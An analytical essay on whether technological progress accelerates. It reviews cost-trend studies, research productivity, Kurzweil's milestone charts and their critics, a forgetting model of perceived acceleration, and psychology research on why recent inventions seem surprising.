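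The sample had only fourteen examples, and they were not chosen at random. The newest include computers, printed circuits and particle accelerators, which are famous because they improved so fast, and there are no everyday twentieth-century products, such as can openers, to balance them. The choice of measure also matters, because an engine's efficiency can never exceed 100%, while the number of components on a circuit has no such limit. Lienhard's trend also led to absurd results within a few decades, since it implies that a technology invented in 2015 would improve about sixtyfold every year.

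### Testing the constant rate

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) later used more data and a stricter test in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They gathered the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each one, they fitted several formulas to the data from before a past date and checked how well each formula predicted later costs.

Moore's law originally described the number of components on a computer chip, which doubled about every two years. Under its general form, the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost instead falls by a constant percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles.

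Wright's law predicted best, but Moore's law was almost as accurate, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight difference. The two are hard to separate because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every five years, then cost falls by 4.4% a year, a constant rate, as Moore's law predicts. Their predictions differ only when production stops growing exponentially. Wright's law then predicts that progress will slow, while Moore's law predicts that it will continue at the same rate.

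A constant rate of progress can be very low. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare three sources of energy. Solar panels cost $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Electricity from nuclear power, which appeared at about the same time, became two or three times as expensive. Coal cost about the same in real terms as in 1890. Across 53 technologies, they found that costs vary randomly around a steady exponential trend, with a different slope for each technology. These trends sometimes break, but rarely and mildly enough that forecasts based on them remain useful.

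*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate how fast technologies without such records improve. It sorts about 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields, using the overlap between two official classification systems. It then measures how central each field's patents are in the citation network. A patent is central if it lies on many of the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. Among thirty technologies with known improvement rates, those with more central patents tended to improve faster, and the paper uses this relationship to estimate a rate for every field.

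The average field improves by 19% a year, but a few very fast fields pull the average up. More than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5% a year. Semiconductor devices improve by 43% a year, combustion engines by 14%, drugs by 7% and candles by 2.8%. The twenty fastest fields all involve software, and the fastest, computer network management, improves by 229% a year. The number of patents in a field, a rough measure of how much research it gets, explains only about 2% of the differences between fields.

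These are predictions from a formula, and they are least reliable for software, where few people have measured performance over long periods. Singh and colleagues also give only one rate per field, and they assume, based on earlier studies, that it is constant. Their results therefore show how much the rates differ between technologies, but not whether any technology is accelerating.

### The exception of computing

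Most of the cost records that support a constant rate are short. Those in the 62-technology study cover 10 to 39 years, too few to reveal a rate that rises slowly over a century. Longer records exist for computing. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, examines six of them, covering the storage, transmission and processing of information and the cost of each. Five go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the doubling time shrank, and the researchers could statistically rule out growth at a constant rate.

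The six records do not show what kind of acceleration occurred. A hyperbolic curve fits them well, but so do two exponential curves joined at a single change in growth rate. Kurzweil's proposal, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, fit slightly worse than the hyperbola on four of the six. The dates at which the hyperbolas would reach infinity are too uncertain to mean anything.

This seems to contradict Lienhard's finding that each technology improves at a constant rate, but the two studies use different definitions of a single technology. Lienhard ended the record of mechanical clocks when electrical and atomic clocks replaced them. The computing records continue through such replacements, from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each kind of machine could improve at a constant rate while computing power grew at an increasing rate,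 as long as each new kind improved faster than the one it replaced.

The rate of progress has even fallen within the era of integrated circuits. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first, then every 18 months, and then every two years. The paper notes that S-shaped curves, whose growth rate declines as a technology matures, can also describe such a history.

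Individual technologies mostly improve at a roughly constant percentage rate for decades, and some slow down as they mature. The rate of improvement has risen most clearly for tasks, such as calculation, that have been done by one technology after another.

### Recent decades

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes the growth rate of income per person in the leading economies as constant for 150 years. At the American rate of about 2% a year, income per person doubles every 35 years and becomes almost twenty times as large in 150. The amount gained each year has grown by the same factor, so progress has accelerated in the weak sense but not in the strong one.

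Productivity growth shows no upward trend either. American output per hour grew quickly from the late 1940s to the early 1970s, more slowly for the next two decades, quickly again for about ten years from the mid-1990s, and then slowly until the pandemic. Computing power increased enormously throughout. Economists most often measure technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that additional labour and capital do not explain. Kremer already had to address its constant or falling growth since the Second World War, which contradicts the simplest form of his model because the world's population had doubled.

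Maintaining even a constant rate of technological progress has taken more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each produces. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors has fallen by about 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported the 6.8% figure from an earlier version of the paper. The economists found research effort rising and research productivity falling in every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

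The Register's conclusion that "we're running out of ideas" depends on measuring progress in percentages, as the economists do. Measured in components added to each chip, research has become far more productive. If density doubles every two years, it rises about a million-fold in forty years. A researcher who now contributes one-eighteenth of the percentage improvement that a predecessor did in the early 1970s therefore adds more than 50,000 times as many components to each chip.

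Scott Alexander replies to the paper that we should, by default, expect exponentially growing inputs to produce constant progress. If 18 times as many researchers each achieved the percentage gains of the early 1970s, transistor density would double about every forty days. Nobody would have thought that likely in 1970, and other fields that hired many more researchers haven't sped up like that either. On this view, the falling productivity of researchers needs no special explanation, such as a decline in the quality of science, because even a healthy field needs more and more people to keep growing steadily as its problems get harder.

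The reply is persuasive as a description, but it does not contradict Bloom and colleagues' finding. Both sides agree that progress in percentage terms would have slowed without the additional researchers. They disagree about whether to be alarmed, which depends on how long the number of researchers can keep growing.

The chip figures also give an estimate of the feedback exponent. Density doubled about every two years and research effort about every ten. After five doublings of density, each further percentage gain therefore took twice as much research. This corresponds to a β of one-fifth and an r of 0.8, if extra researchers do not duplicate one another's work. Jones gives the same value, which implies weak but not strong acceleration. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, density would have risen about 760-fold in forty years instead of a million-fold.

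### How all three records can be true

Growth rates have risen enormously over history, individual technologies mostly improve at constant rates, and the modern economy's growth rate has stayed level while research effort has soared. Jones's model can explain all three. In it, additional researchers can make up for ideas getting harder to find, so growth depends on what determines the number of researchers.

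For most of history, technology determined the size of the population, because better farming supported more people. Davidson argues that this feedback explains the speedup of the last ten thousand years, and that the fall in birth rates explains why it ended. After that, the number of researchers kept growing, because populations were still rising and a larger share of people went into research, but it did not grow ever faster in response to technology. That is enough for steady exponential growth. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, also by Davidson, points out that models of this kind, unlike Roodman's, are consistent with the fact that the growth rate has not increased since 1880.

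The same explanation applies to the constant rates of single technologies. The clockmakers Lienhard studied and Intel's engineers both faced harder problems over time, but their growing industries could pay for more people to solve them. Wright's law also supports this explanation, since production grew exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies. However, direct evidence about research effort exists for only a few technologies, and effort would have had to rise surprisingly closely in step with difficulty to keep clocks improving at a constant rate for five centuries.

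The newest technologies improve much faster than the old ones, yet the whole economy has not accelerated. This is because a technology affects total growth in proportion to how much people spend on it. If computing improves by 40% a year but accounts for 2% of spending, it adds only 0.8 percentage points to growth. As computing gets cheaper, its share of spending may shrink, so that things that improve slowly, such as housing and haircuts, make up more of the economy.

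This explanation fits the evidence but is hard to prove, because it relies on population feedback in the distant past, where the data are worst, and because Garfinkel's single transition would fit the modern figures just as well. The two views differ over what started the acceleration, but they agree that growth at the technological frontier has been roughly steady for more than a century, during which many people have been convinced that it was speeding up.

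## Why does history seem to speed up towards the observer's own time?

People mostly know the past as a series of great events, such as the invention of farming, the printing press and the computer. On almost any list of such events, the gaps get shorter towards the present. If the gaps reflect history itself, progress has accelerated strongly and is still accelerating, regardless of what growth statistics show. But the gaps would also shrink if people remembered recent events better than old ones.

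### Kurzweil's milestones

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) turns such a list into a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". For each event, the chart plots how many years ago it happened against how many years passed before the next one. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change, and the events fall close to a straight line.

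The source list for the *Countdown to Singularity* chart cites papers on fossils and early humans for the distant past, and an encyclopedia and the Computer History Museum's timeline for modern inventions. These sources support the dates, but not Kurzweil's choice of events. He expected this objection and argued that the line did not depend on his choices. He plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they formed the same line with some scatter. He also plotted a tidier set of milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had distilled from thirteen lists.

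The chart's straight line is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since the event. Something that happened 100 years ago can't have been followed by a gap of 1,000 years. Evenly spaced events would still give a flat line, so this limit alone doesn't produce the slope. But a list of about thirty events that includes both the origin of life and the personal computer must have very long gaps in the distant past and very short ones near the present.

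### Would the chart have looked the same in 1800?

In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's argument but complained that his chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the objection further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800 (he actually died in 1790), it would have shown history reaching its climax that year. The inventors of radio and the builders of the first cities would also have placed the climax in their own time.

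Kurzweil told Drum by email that nobody can validly extend a line on such a chart, because a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated this to Kelly and added that the charts were meant only to show past acceleration. He bases his date for the singularity, 2045, on trends in computing.

He is right about the axis. Each equal step to the right leads from 1,000 years ago to 100, then to 10, then to one, and no number of steps reaches today. But Drum extended the line only to the previous month, not into the future. If the line describes a law of history, it should hold for the last thirty years as well as for the last three billion. The chart does stop early for an innocent reason. Kurzweil could plot an event only once the next one had happened, so the last event he could plot was the personal computer.

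### Why the type of curve matters

Kelly's argument is correct for exponential growth, under which most progress is always recent. An exponential curve scaled to fit the page always shows the same long flat stretch followed by the same steep rise. Kelly later added drawings by Philip Winston that extend such a curve by ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that used to look vertical becomes part of the flat stretch, and a new vertical part appears at the end.

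Kurzweil agrees that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but he points out that the internet's steady growth had far greater effects once the network was large.

Hyperbolic growth is different because its climax stays at a fixed date as observers move towards it. If doublings take eight years, then four, then two and so on, someone who understands the pattern after eight years expects growth to reach infinity in another eight, and someone who understands it after twelve years expects this in another four, so both predict year 16.

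Kelly confuses the two kinds of graph when he writes that exponential growth appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. On Kurzweil's chart, it would not. If major events became twice as frequent every century, they would have been about equally frequent ten years ago, one year ago and one month ago, so the line would level off towards the right. The line would stay straight all the way to the present only if events became ten times as frequent whenever the time before the present shrank tenfold, which is hyperbolic growth.

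Kurzweil makes the same mistake, according to Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. His book calls the pattern exponential, yet a few pages later it explains mathematical singularities with a graph of 1/x, which has essentially the same shape as his own chart turned around. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to 27 of Modis's milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet:

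milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29, one per century in 1829, and infinitely many in 2029.

A curve with its own date is a better answer to Drum than Kurzweil's. In August 2005, its formula puts milestones about eleven years apart instead of a week. But it also creates a problem for Kelly. Modis's list dates the Industrial Revolution to about 1775 and the next milestone, which combines modern physics, electricity and the car, to about 1900. For the line to stay straight up to 1800, the next milestone should have followed the Industrial Revolution within about twelve years, but it took 125. A chart of these milestones drawn in 1800 would therefore have levelled off instead of heading towards a climax.

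But Franklin would have made his own list instead of using Modis's, and he would probably have included some events from his own time that hardly anyone would now call milestones in the history of the universe. So although Kelly's objection fails as a claim about curves, the people who draw them could still make history seem to speed up towards their own time by including too many recent events.

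When Kelly reposted his essay in 2026, a reader made the separate criticism that the argument concerns smooth growth, but society might reorganise suddenly, as water freezes suddenly while its temperature falls steadily. In what appears to be his reply, Kelly accepted this and said such a transition could come "any day now".

### The historian of 1525

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a pattern like Kurzweil's and then gave a reason to distrust it. He supposed that history converges in 2040 and counted back from there in 80-year lifetimes, doubling the distance each time. The table shows most of his series.

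| Years before 2040 | Date | What happened at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa |
| 10,240 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 5,120 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 2,560 | 500 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 1,280 | AD 760 | Book printing in China |
| 640 | 1400 | Renaissance, voyages of exploration, guns |
| 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
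| 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
| 80 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
| 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web |

Schmidhuber allows an error of about 10% on each date, or 500 years for writing. Most rows also cover several developments, so there is a lot of freedom to make history fit the pattern.

He then imagined a historian in 1525. Western printing had arrived in about 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the next great events would follow after 12 years, 6 years, 3 years and so on, and the dates would converge on 1540. Other events that seemed important in 1525, but that most people have since forgotten, might have strengthened the pattern.

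Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. For example, the period from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second is twice as long. Comparing many lists, as Kurzweil did, would not remove such a bias, because their compilers all lived at about the same time.

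Schmidhuber also admits that he would very much like to witness the convergence and, having been born in 1963, should not expect to live long past 2040. He warns that this may lead him to notice patterns that fit his wishes and ignore others. The question still troubled him when he updated the paper (Schmidhuber, 2012).

### A model of forgetting

Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that people make ten notable inventions every year, with no acceleration, and that the chance that anyone still remembers an invention is 1 divided by its age in years. People would then remember half of the inventions from two years ago and one in a hundred of those from a century ago.

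| Years ago | Inventions made | Inventions remembered | Average gap between remembered inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 7 | 1.7 months |
| 2 to 4 | 20 | 7 | 3.5 months |
| 4 to 8 | 40 | 7 | 7 months |
| 64 to 128 | 640 | 7 | 9 years |
| 512 to 1,024 | 5,120 | 7 | 74 years |

Each period is twice as long as the one after it and contains twice as many inventions, but people remember half as large a share of them. They therefore remember the same number from every period. The number remembered from between a and b years ago is 10 × ln(b/a), which is 6.9 whenever b is twice a. The gaps between remembered inventions halve from each period to the next, whenever the observer lives, so a historian in 1525 would get the same table as a historian today.

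Any steady loss of older events makes a constant rate of invention look like acceleration, even if the share of inventions people remember falls at a different rate from the one in the table. If the share fell with the square root of age, so that people remembered a tenth of the inventions from a century ago, the gaps between remembered inventions would still shrink towards the present, but more slowly than in the table. The gaps would shrink faster if people forgot faster.

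In the model, the number of remembered inventions per year of history is:

10 / (observer's year − t)

This is Korotayev's formula with a different numerator and with the observer's own year in place of 2029. His hyperbola fits the milestones, explaining 99.9% of the variation, but forgetting alone would also produce a hyperbola, so we can't tell from the fit whether history really accelerated.

The date at which the curve reaches infinity might show whether forgetting explains the speed-up, since forgetting should put that date in the year when someone made the list. Modis counted back from 2000, and Korotayev's curve reaches infinity in 2029. But this 29-year difference depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Adding 29 years to the age of writing changes it by less than 1%, while adding them to the age of the transistor, which is about 50 years on the list, changes it by more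 than half. Recent milestones are also the hardest to choose, because it is hard to know which will still seem important in a few centuries.

### Modis's lists

Modis started with 302 dates from thirteen lists. He grouped them into periods that get longer towards the past, choosing the periods so that each held one cluster of dates. He took the peaks of these clusters as his 28 milestones.

To measure how much each milestone changed the world, Modis defined its importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were about equally important. The added complexity is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the gap to the next milestone, so a graph of it contains no information beyond the gaps between the dates. Life appeared two billion years before the next milestone, while the cluster that includes the transistor and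 nuclear energy came 45 years before the next. By this measure, the cluster added 44 million times as much complexity as the appearance of life.

Some of the lists seem to follow Schmidhuber's rule. Sagan mapped the history of the universe onto a one-year calendar, using months for the early part and seconds for the end. Modis noticed that in places Sagan seemed to fill the calendar's slots one by one instead of following the spacing of the events. The milestones in the lists also follow the branch of life that leads to the people who wrote them. They include the first primates, the first orangutan and the split between humans and chimpanzees, but nothing from the last 100 million years of insect evolution.

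The lists are least reliable for the most recent period. Modis added a list of his own, partly because only one of the other twelve, Sagan's, covered the twentieth century. Some milestones from the last hundred years rested on a single entry, so he could not calculate their margin of error from disagreements between lists and used the average error instead. Kurzweil's fifteen lists include two by Modis, so they are not all independent.

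Korotayev points to a more independent series, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled in Moscow at almost the same time as Modis was working in Geneva. Panov used entirely different sources, and neither man knew of the other, yet both series accelerate in much the same way. Their agreement makes it unlikely that either man adjusted the dates to fit a curve, but it does not rule out a bias shared by everyone living around 2000.

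Sandberg notes that Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same milestones. Kurzweil saw continuing acceleration, while Modis thought that an S-shaped curve fitted slightly better and that the rate of change had peaked in about 1990. Modis contrasted the S-shaped curve with an "exponential" one on which the next gaps between milestones would last 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3.0 years and so on, each less than half the one before. That curve is exponential when plotted against the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time, because the remaining gaps add up to about 25 years and infinitely many milestones would therefore occur before about 2020.

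The exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis's update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which uses twenty more years of data, reports that none had appeared. The S-shaped curve implied that the next one would come in about 2033. However, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next one in 2050–2052. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) still expects the flow of new milestones to slow soon. Korotayev's hyperbola implies between four and five milestones from 2000 to 2025, while Modis has counted one since the internet. Someone with a lower threshold for "major" events could find the others, which is a weakness of any forecast about such events.

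Short lists make it even easier to find a pattern. Sandberg describes an equation by Gerald Hawkins, based on five data points, for the timing of "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking. Each interval between mindsteps is a quarter as long as the one before, so the predicted dates converge on 2053.

Forgetting can't explain every list, however. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the development of the cosmos slowed down for the first few billion years after the Big Bang. The events of the early universe are therefore crowded together at the far end of the list, rather than towards the observer. But physicists work out those events from theory and observation, so nobody has to remember them.

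### What measurements can rescue

Defenders of acceleration can reply that measured series, such as population and output, don't depend on memory in this way. A country's recorded population for 1820 stays the same even if historians forget most of the inventions of the 1820s.

We can also use measurements to test whether the climax moves with the observer. On a hyperbola, the population doubles whenever the time left until infinity halves, so two population figures are enough to estimate the date of the infinity. Kremer's figures for AD 1 and 1500 give a date of about 2500, those for 1500 and 1800 give 2068, those for 1800 and 1900 give 2024, and those for 1900 and 1960 give 2030. The dates vary, and population growth has since slowed, so none of them is a good forecast. But someone in 1800 would have put the infinity 268 years in the future, a result that forgetting can't produce. Kelly's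 argument implies that they would have put it in 1800.

Measurements therefore support the view that the strong acceleration of the last few centuries is real, but they are less helpful for the distant past. They are also still somewhat biased, because researchers tend to look up the records of technologies that became famous.

The most recent part of Kurzweil's chart does not match measured economic growth. According to Korotayev's formula, milestones were coming five times as often in 2000 as in 1880, but income per person in the United States grew at a roughly constant rate over that period.

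## Why does a technology seem surprising when it has only just arrived?

A recent invention can surprise people even when technology is progressing at a steady rate, so their surprise needs a separate explanation. Psychologists have studied surprise with quizzes, races and short stories, and their theories make different predictions about how it depends on an event's recency and on how near the event was beforehand.

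### What makes an event surprising?

The simplest account is that an event is surprising if people thought it improbable. *Making Sense of Surprise* (Maguire, Maguire and Keane) describes a test of this by the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein. He gave people multiple-choice questions, asked how confident they were in each answer, and then told them the correct one. The less probable they had thought the correct answer, the more it surprised them.

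If this is right, how surprising a technology seems depends on how near people thought it was before it arrived, not on how recently it arrived. Suppose an engineer in 1902 thought aeroplanes were fifty years away. The Wright brothers' flight in 1903 should have greatly surprised that engineer. But the forecast is just as wrong today as it was in 1903, so this account doesn't explain why the surprise should fade as the aeroplane gets older.

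The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren found that people can be more surprised by an outcome they consider more likely. They asked people about Erik, a runner with two laps to go in a 5,000-metre race. Some read that all the runners were bunched together, and others that Erik was second, with one runner ahead and the rest far behind. Those who read that he was second gave him a better chance of winning (37% against 14%), yet said they would be slightly more surprised if he won (4.16 against 3.96 on a five-point scale).

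Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on the contrast between what happened and what people thought more likely. When the runners are bunched together, there is no favourite for Erik to beat, so his win is less surprising. If ten firms are each developing a different battery, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding first, few people will be surprised by whichever one wins. If experts give one battery a 70% chance and its only rival 30%, a win for the rival should be more surprising, even though it is three times as likely as a win for any one of the ten. For many inventions, the more likely outcome is that nothing arrives, so the contrast is largest when people were confident that the technology was still far off.

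Maguire and colleagues argue instead that an event is surprising when people struggle to fit it into their understanding of the situation. In one experiment, they asked students how likely it was to rain the next day and how surprised they would be if it did. Students who read that it rains one day a week put the chance of rain at 15% and their surprise at 2.6 out of 7. When the same students read that high pressure would bring clear, sunny weather, they put the chance of rain at almost the same level, 16%, but their surprise at 5.2. Rain fits the idea that it rains now and then, but not a detailed forecast of sunshine.

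Beliefs about technology can also be general or detailed. Someone who thinks only that a major invention comes along every few years may not be surprised by a new one. Someone who has just read a detailed article on why that invention is decades away should be astonished, even if both people had thought it equally unlikely to arrive that year. Maguire, Moser and colleagues later argued more generally, in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (2018), that an event is surprising when it undermines the model a person was using to judge probabilities.

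### Does an explanation reduce surprise?

If surprise comes from difficulty in making sense of an event, a good explanation should make the event less surprising. In a story from another of Maguire and colleagues' experiments, Anna sets her alarm for 7 a.m. before a job interview, and it fails to ring. Across sixteen such stories, students rated their surprise at the unexpected ending 4.95 out of 7 with no added detail and 4.46 when the story included a cause, such as a power cut. An irrelevant detail, such as Anna sleeping well, did not reduce their surprise.

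The researchers then used the same stories to test the contrast hypothesis. They measured contrast as the probability of the expected ending minus that of the unexpected one, and found no significant correlation with surprise (0.30). But they had only 32 endings, so they could have missed a real effect of moderate size. The results also fit poorly with their own theory, because the best predictor of surprise was how probable the ending seemed (a correlation of −0.52).

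Explanations may make an event less surprising by making it seem more likely. On average, students gave the unexpected endings a 15% chance without a cause and a 24% chance with one. This is a mistake, since a power cut and a failed alarm together cannot be more likely than a failed alarm alone. But because people make this mistake, the low-probability account can also explain why a power cut makes the failed alarm less surprising.

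Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, propose that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. They wrote stories with two possible endings. In one, Rebecca goes for a swim at the beach and then notices that her skin has turned either red or turquoise. On a 7-point scale of surprise, students rated endings with familiar explanations, such as red skin, 3.9 and endings without them, such as turquoise skin, 5.7. But turquoise skin is also far less probable than sunburn, so this comparison can't show whether surprise depends on how hard an event is to explain or how improbable it is.

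Foster and Keane also asked some of the students to write an explanation before rating their surprise. These students gave an average rating of 4.4, against 5.3 for students who answered simple comprehension questions instead. In a similar earlier experiment by Maguire and colleagues, writing an explanation made hardly any difference (4.84 against 5.01). Their students were less surprised only when the story presented the explanation as a fact, which lowered the rating to 3.97. The results may differ because Maguire and colleagues compared the explainers with students who had only read the stories. Foster and Keane's comprehension questions may have raised surprise in the comparison group, rather than the explanations lowering it.

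Other psychologists doubt that difficulty explaining an event is the main cause of surprise. Gerten's *Understanding Unpredictability* reports two experiments suggesting that surprise depends on how unexpected an event is, not on how easily people can make sense of it. In *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise*, Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl (2017) consider the evidence that explanatory difficulty affects surprise to be inconclusive. Unexpectedness therefore has the strongest support as a cause, though explanatory difficulty may also contribute.

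The table shows what each account implies for technology.

| Account | A technology is most surprising if | Role of prior nearness | Role of recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | People thought that it was unlikely to arrive | Large | None, if people remember what they expected |
| Contrast | People were confident of a different outcome | Large, especially if they were sure that it was far off | None, if people remember what they expected |
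| Difficulty of explanation | People can't explain how it came about | Large at first, but smaller once someone explains the breakthrough | Indirect, because explanations spread over time |

All three accounts can explain why people are astonished by a technology that seemed far off the day before. They are much less helpful for explaining why someone still marvels at it ten years later, when it obviously exists and plenty of people can explain where it came from.

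### Alternatives that come easily to mind

Recency matters more in a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. According to Foster and Keane's summary in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, an event seems abnormal, and therefore surprising, if people can easily think of alternatives to it. They don't need to have expected any of these alternatives, because they can think of them afterwards. A technology could then be surprising years after its arrival, as long as people found it easy to imagine the world without it.

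Some alternatives are so easy to imagine that they seem almost to have happened. In *Propensities and Counterfactuals*, a chapter based on a 1990 paper, Kahneman and Varey (2008) call statements such as "she almost missed her plane" close counterfactuals. Someone who makes such a statement is claiming that events really did come close to turning out differently.

Kahneman and Varey distinguish two kinds of probability that could make an alternative outcome seem close. A disposition is the probability of an outcome before the episode begins, such as a reliable penalty taker's strong disposition to score. A propensity is the probability as the episode unfolds. Once the ball is flying towards the post, even the best penalty taker has a propensity to miss. They argue that people judge whether something almost happened by its propensity and ignore its disposition. If the ball goes in off the post,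 people say that the player almost missed, however good the player usually is.

An invention's disposition would be how likely its arrival seemed to people before the decisive work began, and its propensity would depend on how that work went. For example, an aeroplane that nearly crashes before its first successful flight comes close to failing, even if everyone had expected it to fly.

### Changing the latest event

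When people imagine how things could have gone differently, they tend to change the most recent event. Segura and McCloy (2003), in *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*, describe a well-known demonstration by Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and will win £1,000 each if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, Cooper then tosses tails, and they both lose. Most people think the pair could more easily have won by Cooper tossing heads than by Jones tossing tails, and they expect Cooper to feel guiltier. Yet either change would have won the money, and both were equally likely.

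This result appears reliable. Killingberg (2023) replicated it with 211 people and a related experiment with 664. Nordbø (2023), in *Revisiting Temporality Effect*, also replicated it, and found that people mentally change the latest event after good outcomes as well as bad ones. This matters here because many inventions are good news. But the effect is easy to disturb. It disappeared or reversed in an extension of Nordbø's study, and Walsh and Byrne could produce or reverse it by rewording the conditions for winning.

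Segura and McCloy used a more ordinary story, in which Maria does some household tasks, leaves home and has a car accident. The students had to say which task she could have skipped to avoid it. When the story listed nine tasks, 26% of students chose the last one and no more than 10% chose any other. When it listed only three, students did not choose the last one significantly more often than the others. The history of technology is a long list of events, which should favour this tendency to choose the last item.

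In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O’Neill and Henne estimated the size of the tendency by fitting a mathematical model to people's judgments about what had caused a package to reach its destination after three events. In the best-fitting version, people who imagined alternatives left the first event unchanged with a probability of 92%, the second with 71% and the third with 17%. The researchers inferred these figures from the judgments and did not observe what the participants imagined.

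The usual explanation is that people treat earlier events as the background and later ones as open to change. This explanation doesn't depend on the latest event being fresher in memory. Segura and McCloy report that people still imagine changing the later action when a story mentions it first.

Inventions may encourage this way of thinking even more than coin tosses do, because later inventions often depend on earlier ones. A person imagining the world without electricity also has to remove lamps, telephones, computers and much else, but a person imagining it without a gadget that came out last year has to remove only the gadget, because nobody has had time to build on it.

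However, the preference for imagining a different outcome to the latest event applies to independent events, such as two coin tosses. When each event causes the next, people tend to imagine the first one going differently. Someone who sees the aeroplane, the jet engine and the Moon rocket as links in a chain might therefore imagine history changing from the Wright brothers onwards. The experiments also varied the order of events, not how long ago they happened, so applying them to recency requires a further assumption.

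### When did something "almost" happen?

In *Understanding “almost”*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum tested what makes an alternative seem close. They showed 40 people pictures of a boy throwing a ball that fails to reach a target area. In some pictures, a wall stood in front of the target. A ball that stopped just short of the wall was near the target, but the boy might have had to throw much harder to get it over the wall.

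The participants' judgments of whether the ball almost reached the target correlated more strongly with the extra force the throw needed (0.94) than with the distance to the target (0.82). An outcome that didn't happen therefore seems close if a small change to the cause would have produced it.

By this standard, a world without a recent invention is close to ours. We would lack an invention from last year if it had been delayed by a year or so, but we would lack the printing press only if it had been delayed by almost six centuries. This closeness doesn't settle whether any surprise is justified.

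Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum also question Kahneman and Varey's claim that dispositions don't matter. They imagine Gerstenberg playing basketball against Michael Jordan. If Jordan wins 11–10, it sounds natural to say that Gerstenberg almost beat him, but if Gerstenberg wins 11–10, it sounds odd to say that Jordan almost won. People would be more likely to exclaim that Jordan lost.

Their first test did not support this idea, because telling people whether the boy usually hit the target had no effect on their judgments. They then showed another 40 people a player's practice throws at a dartboard, followed by one throw that missed the centre. Participants rated that throw from −50 ("missed") to 50 ("almost hit"). The average rating was 8 for players who had practised badly and −12 for those who had practised well. Distance from the centre had a larger effect, with averages of 20 for near misses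 and −24 for wide throws. Expectations therefore seem to affect these judgments, but less than distance does, and only when people can see clear evidence of what to expect.

In a final experiment with colliding balls, participants denied that a white ball had "almost caused" a black ball to go through a gate when the white ball had narrowly missed the black one. A slightly different path would have let the white ball knock the black ball through the gate, but the white ball had no effect on what happened. People therefore do not always say "almost" when a small change would have produced the outcome.

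In the darts result, people were more willing to say that an outcome almost happened if they had not expected it. When a technology has low prior nearness, people expected it not to arrive. Once it does, they should be less inclined to say that it "almost didn't come", just as they wouldn't say that Jordan almost won. They are still surprised, but because the technology contradicted their expectations rather than because it seems to have nearly failed to arrive. Low prior nearness and recency may therefore cause surprise in different ways.

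### From memory to surprise

These findings suggest an explanation of why recent technologies seem surprising. It has three steps.

1. People remember the world without a recent invention.
2. Because they remember that world, they can easily imagine it continuing.
3. Because they can easily imagine it continuing, the invention seems as if it might not have come.

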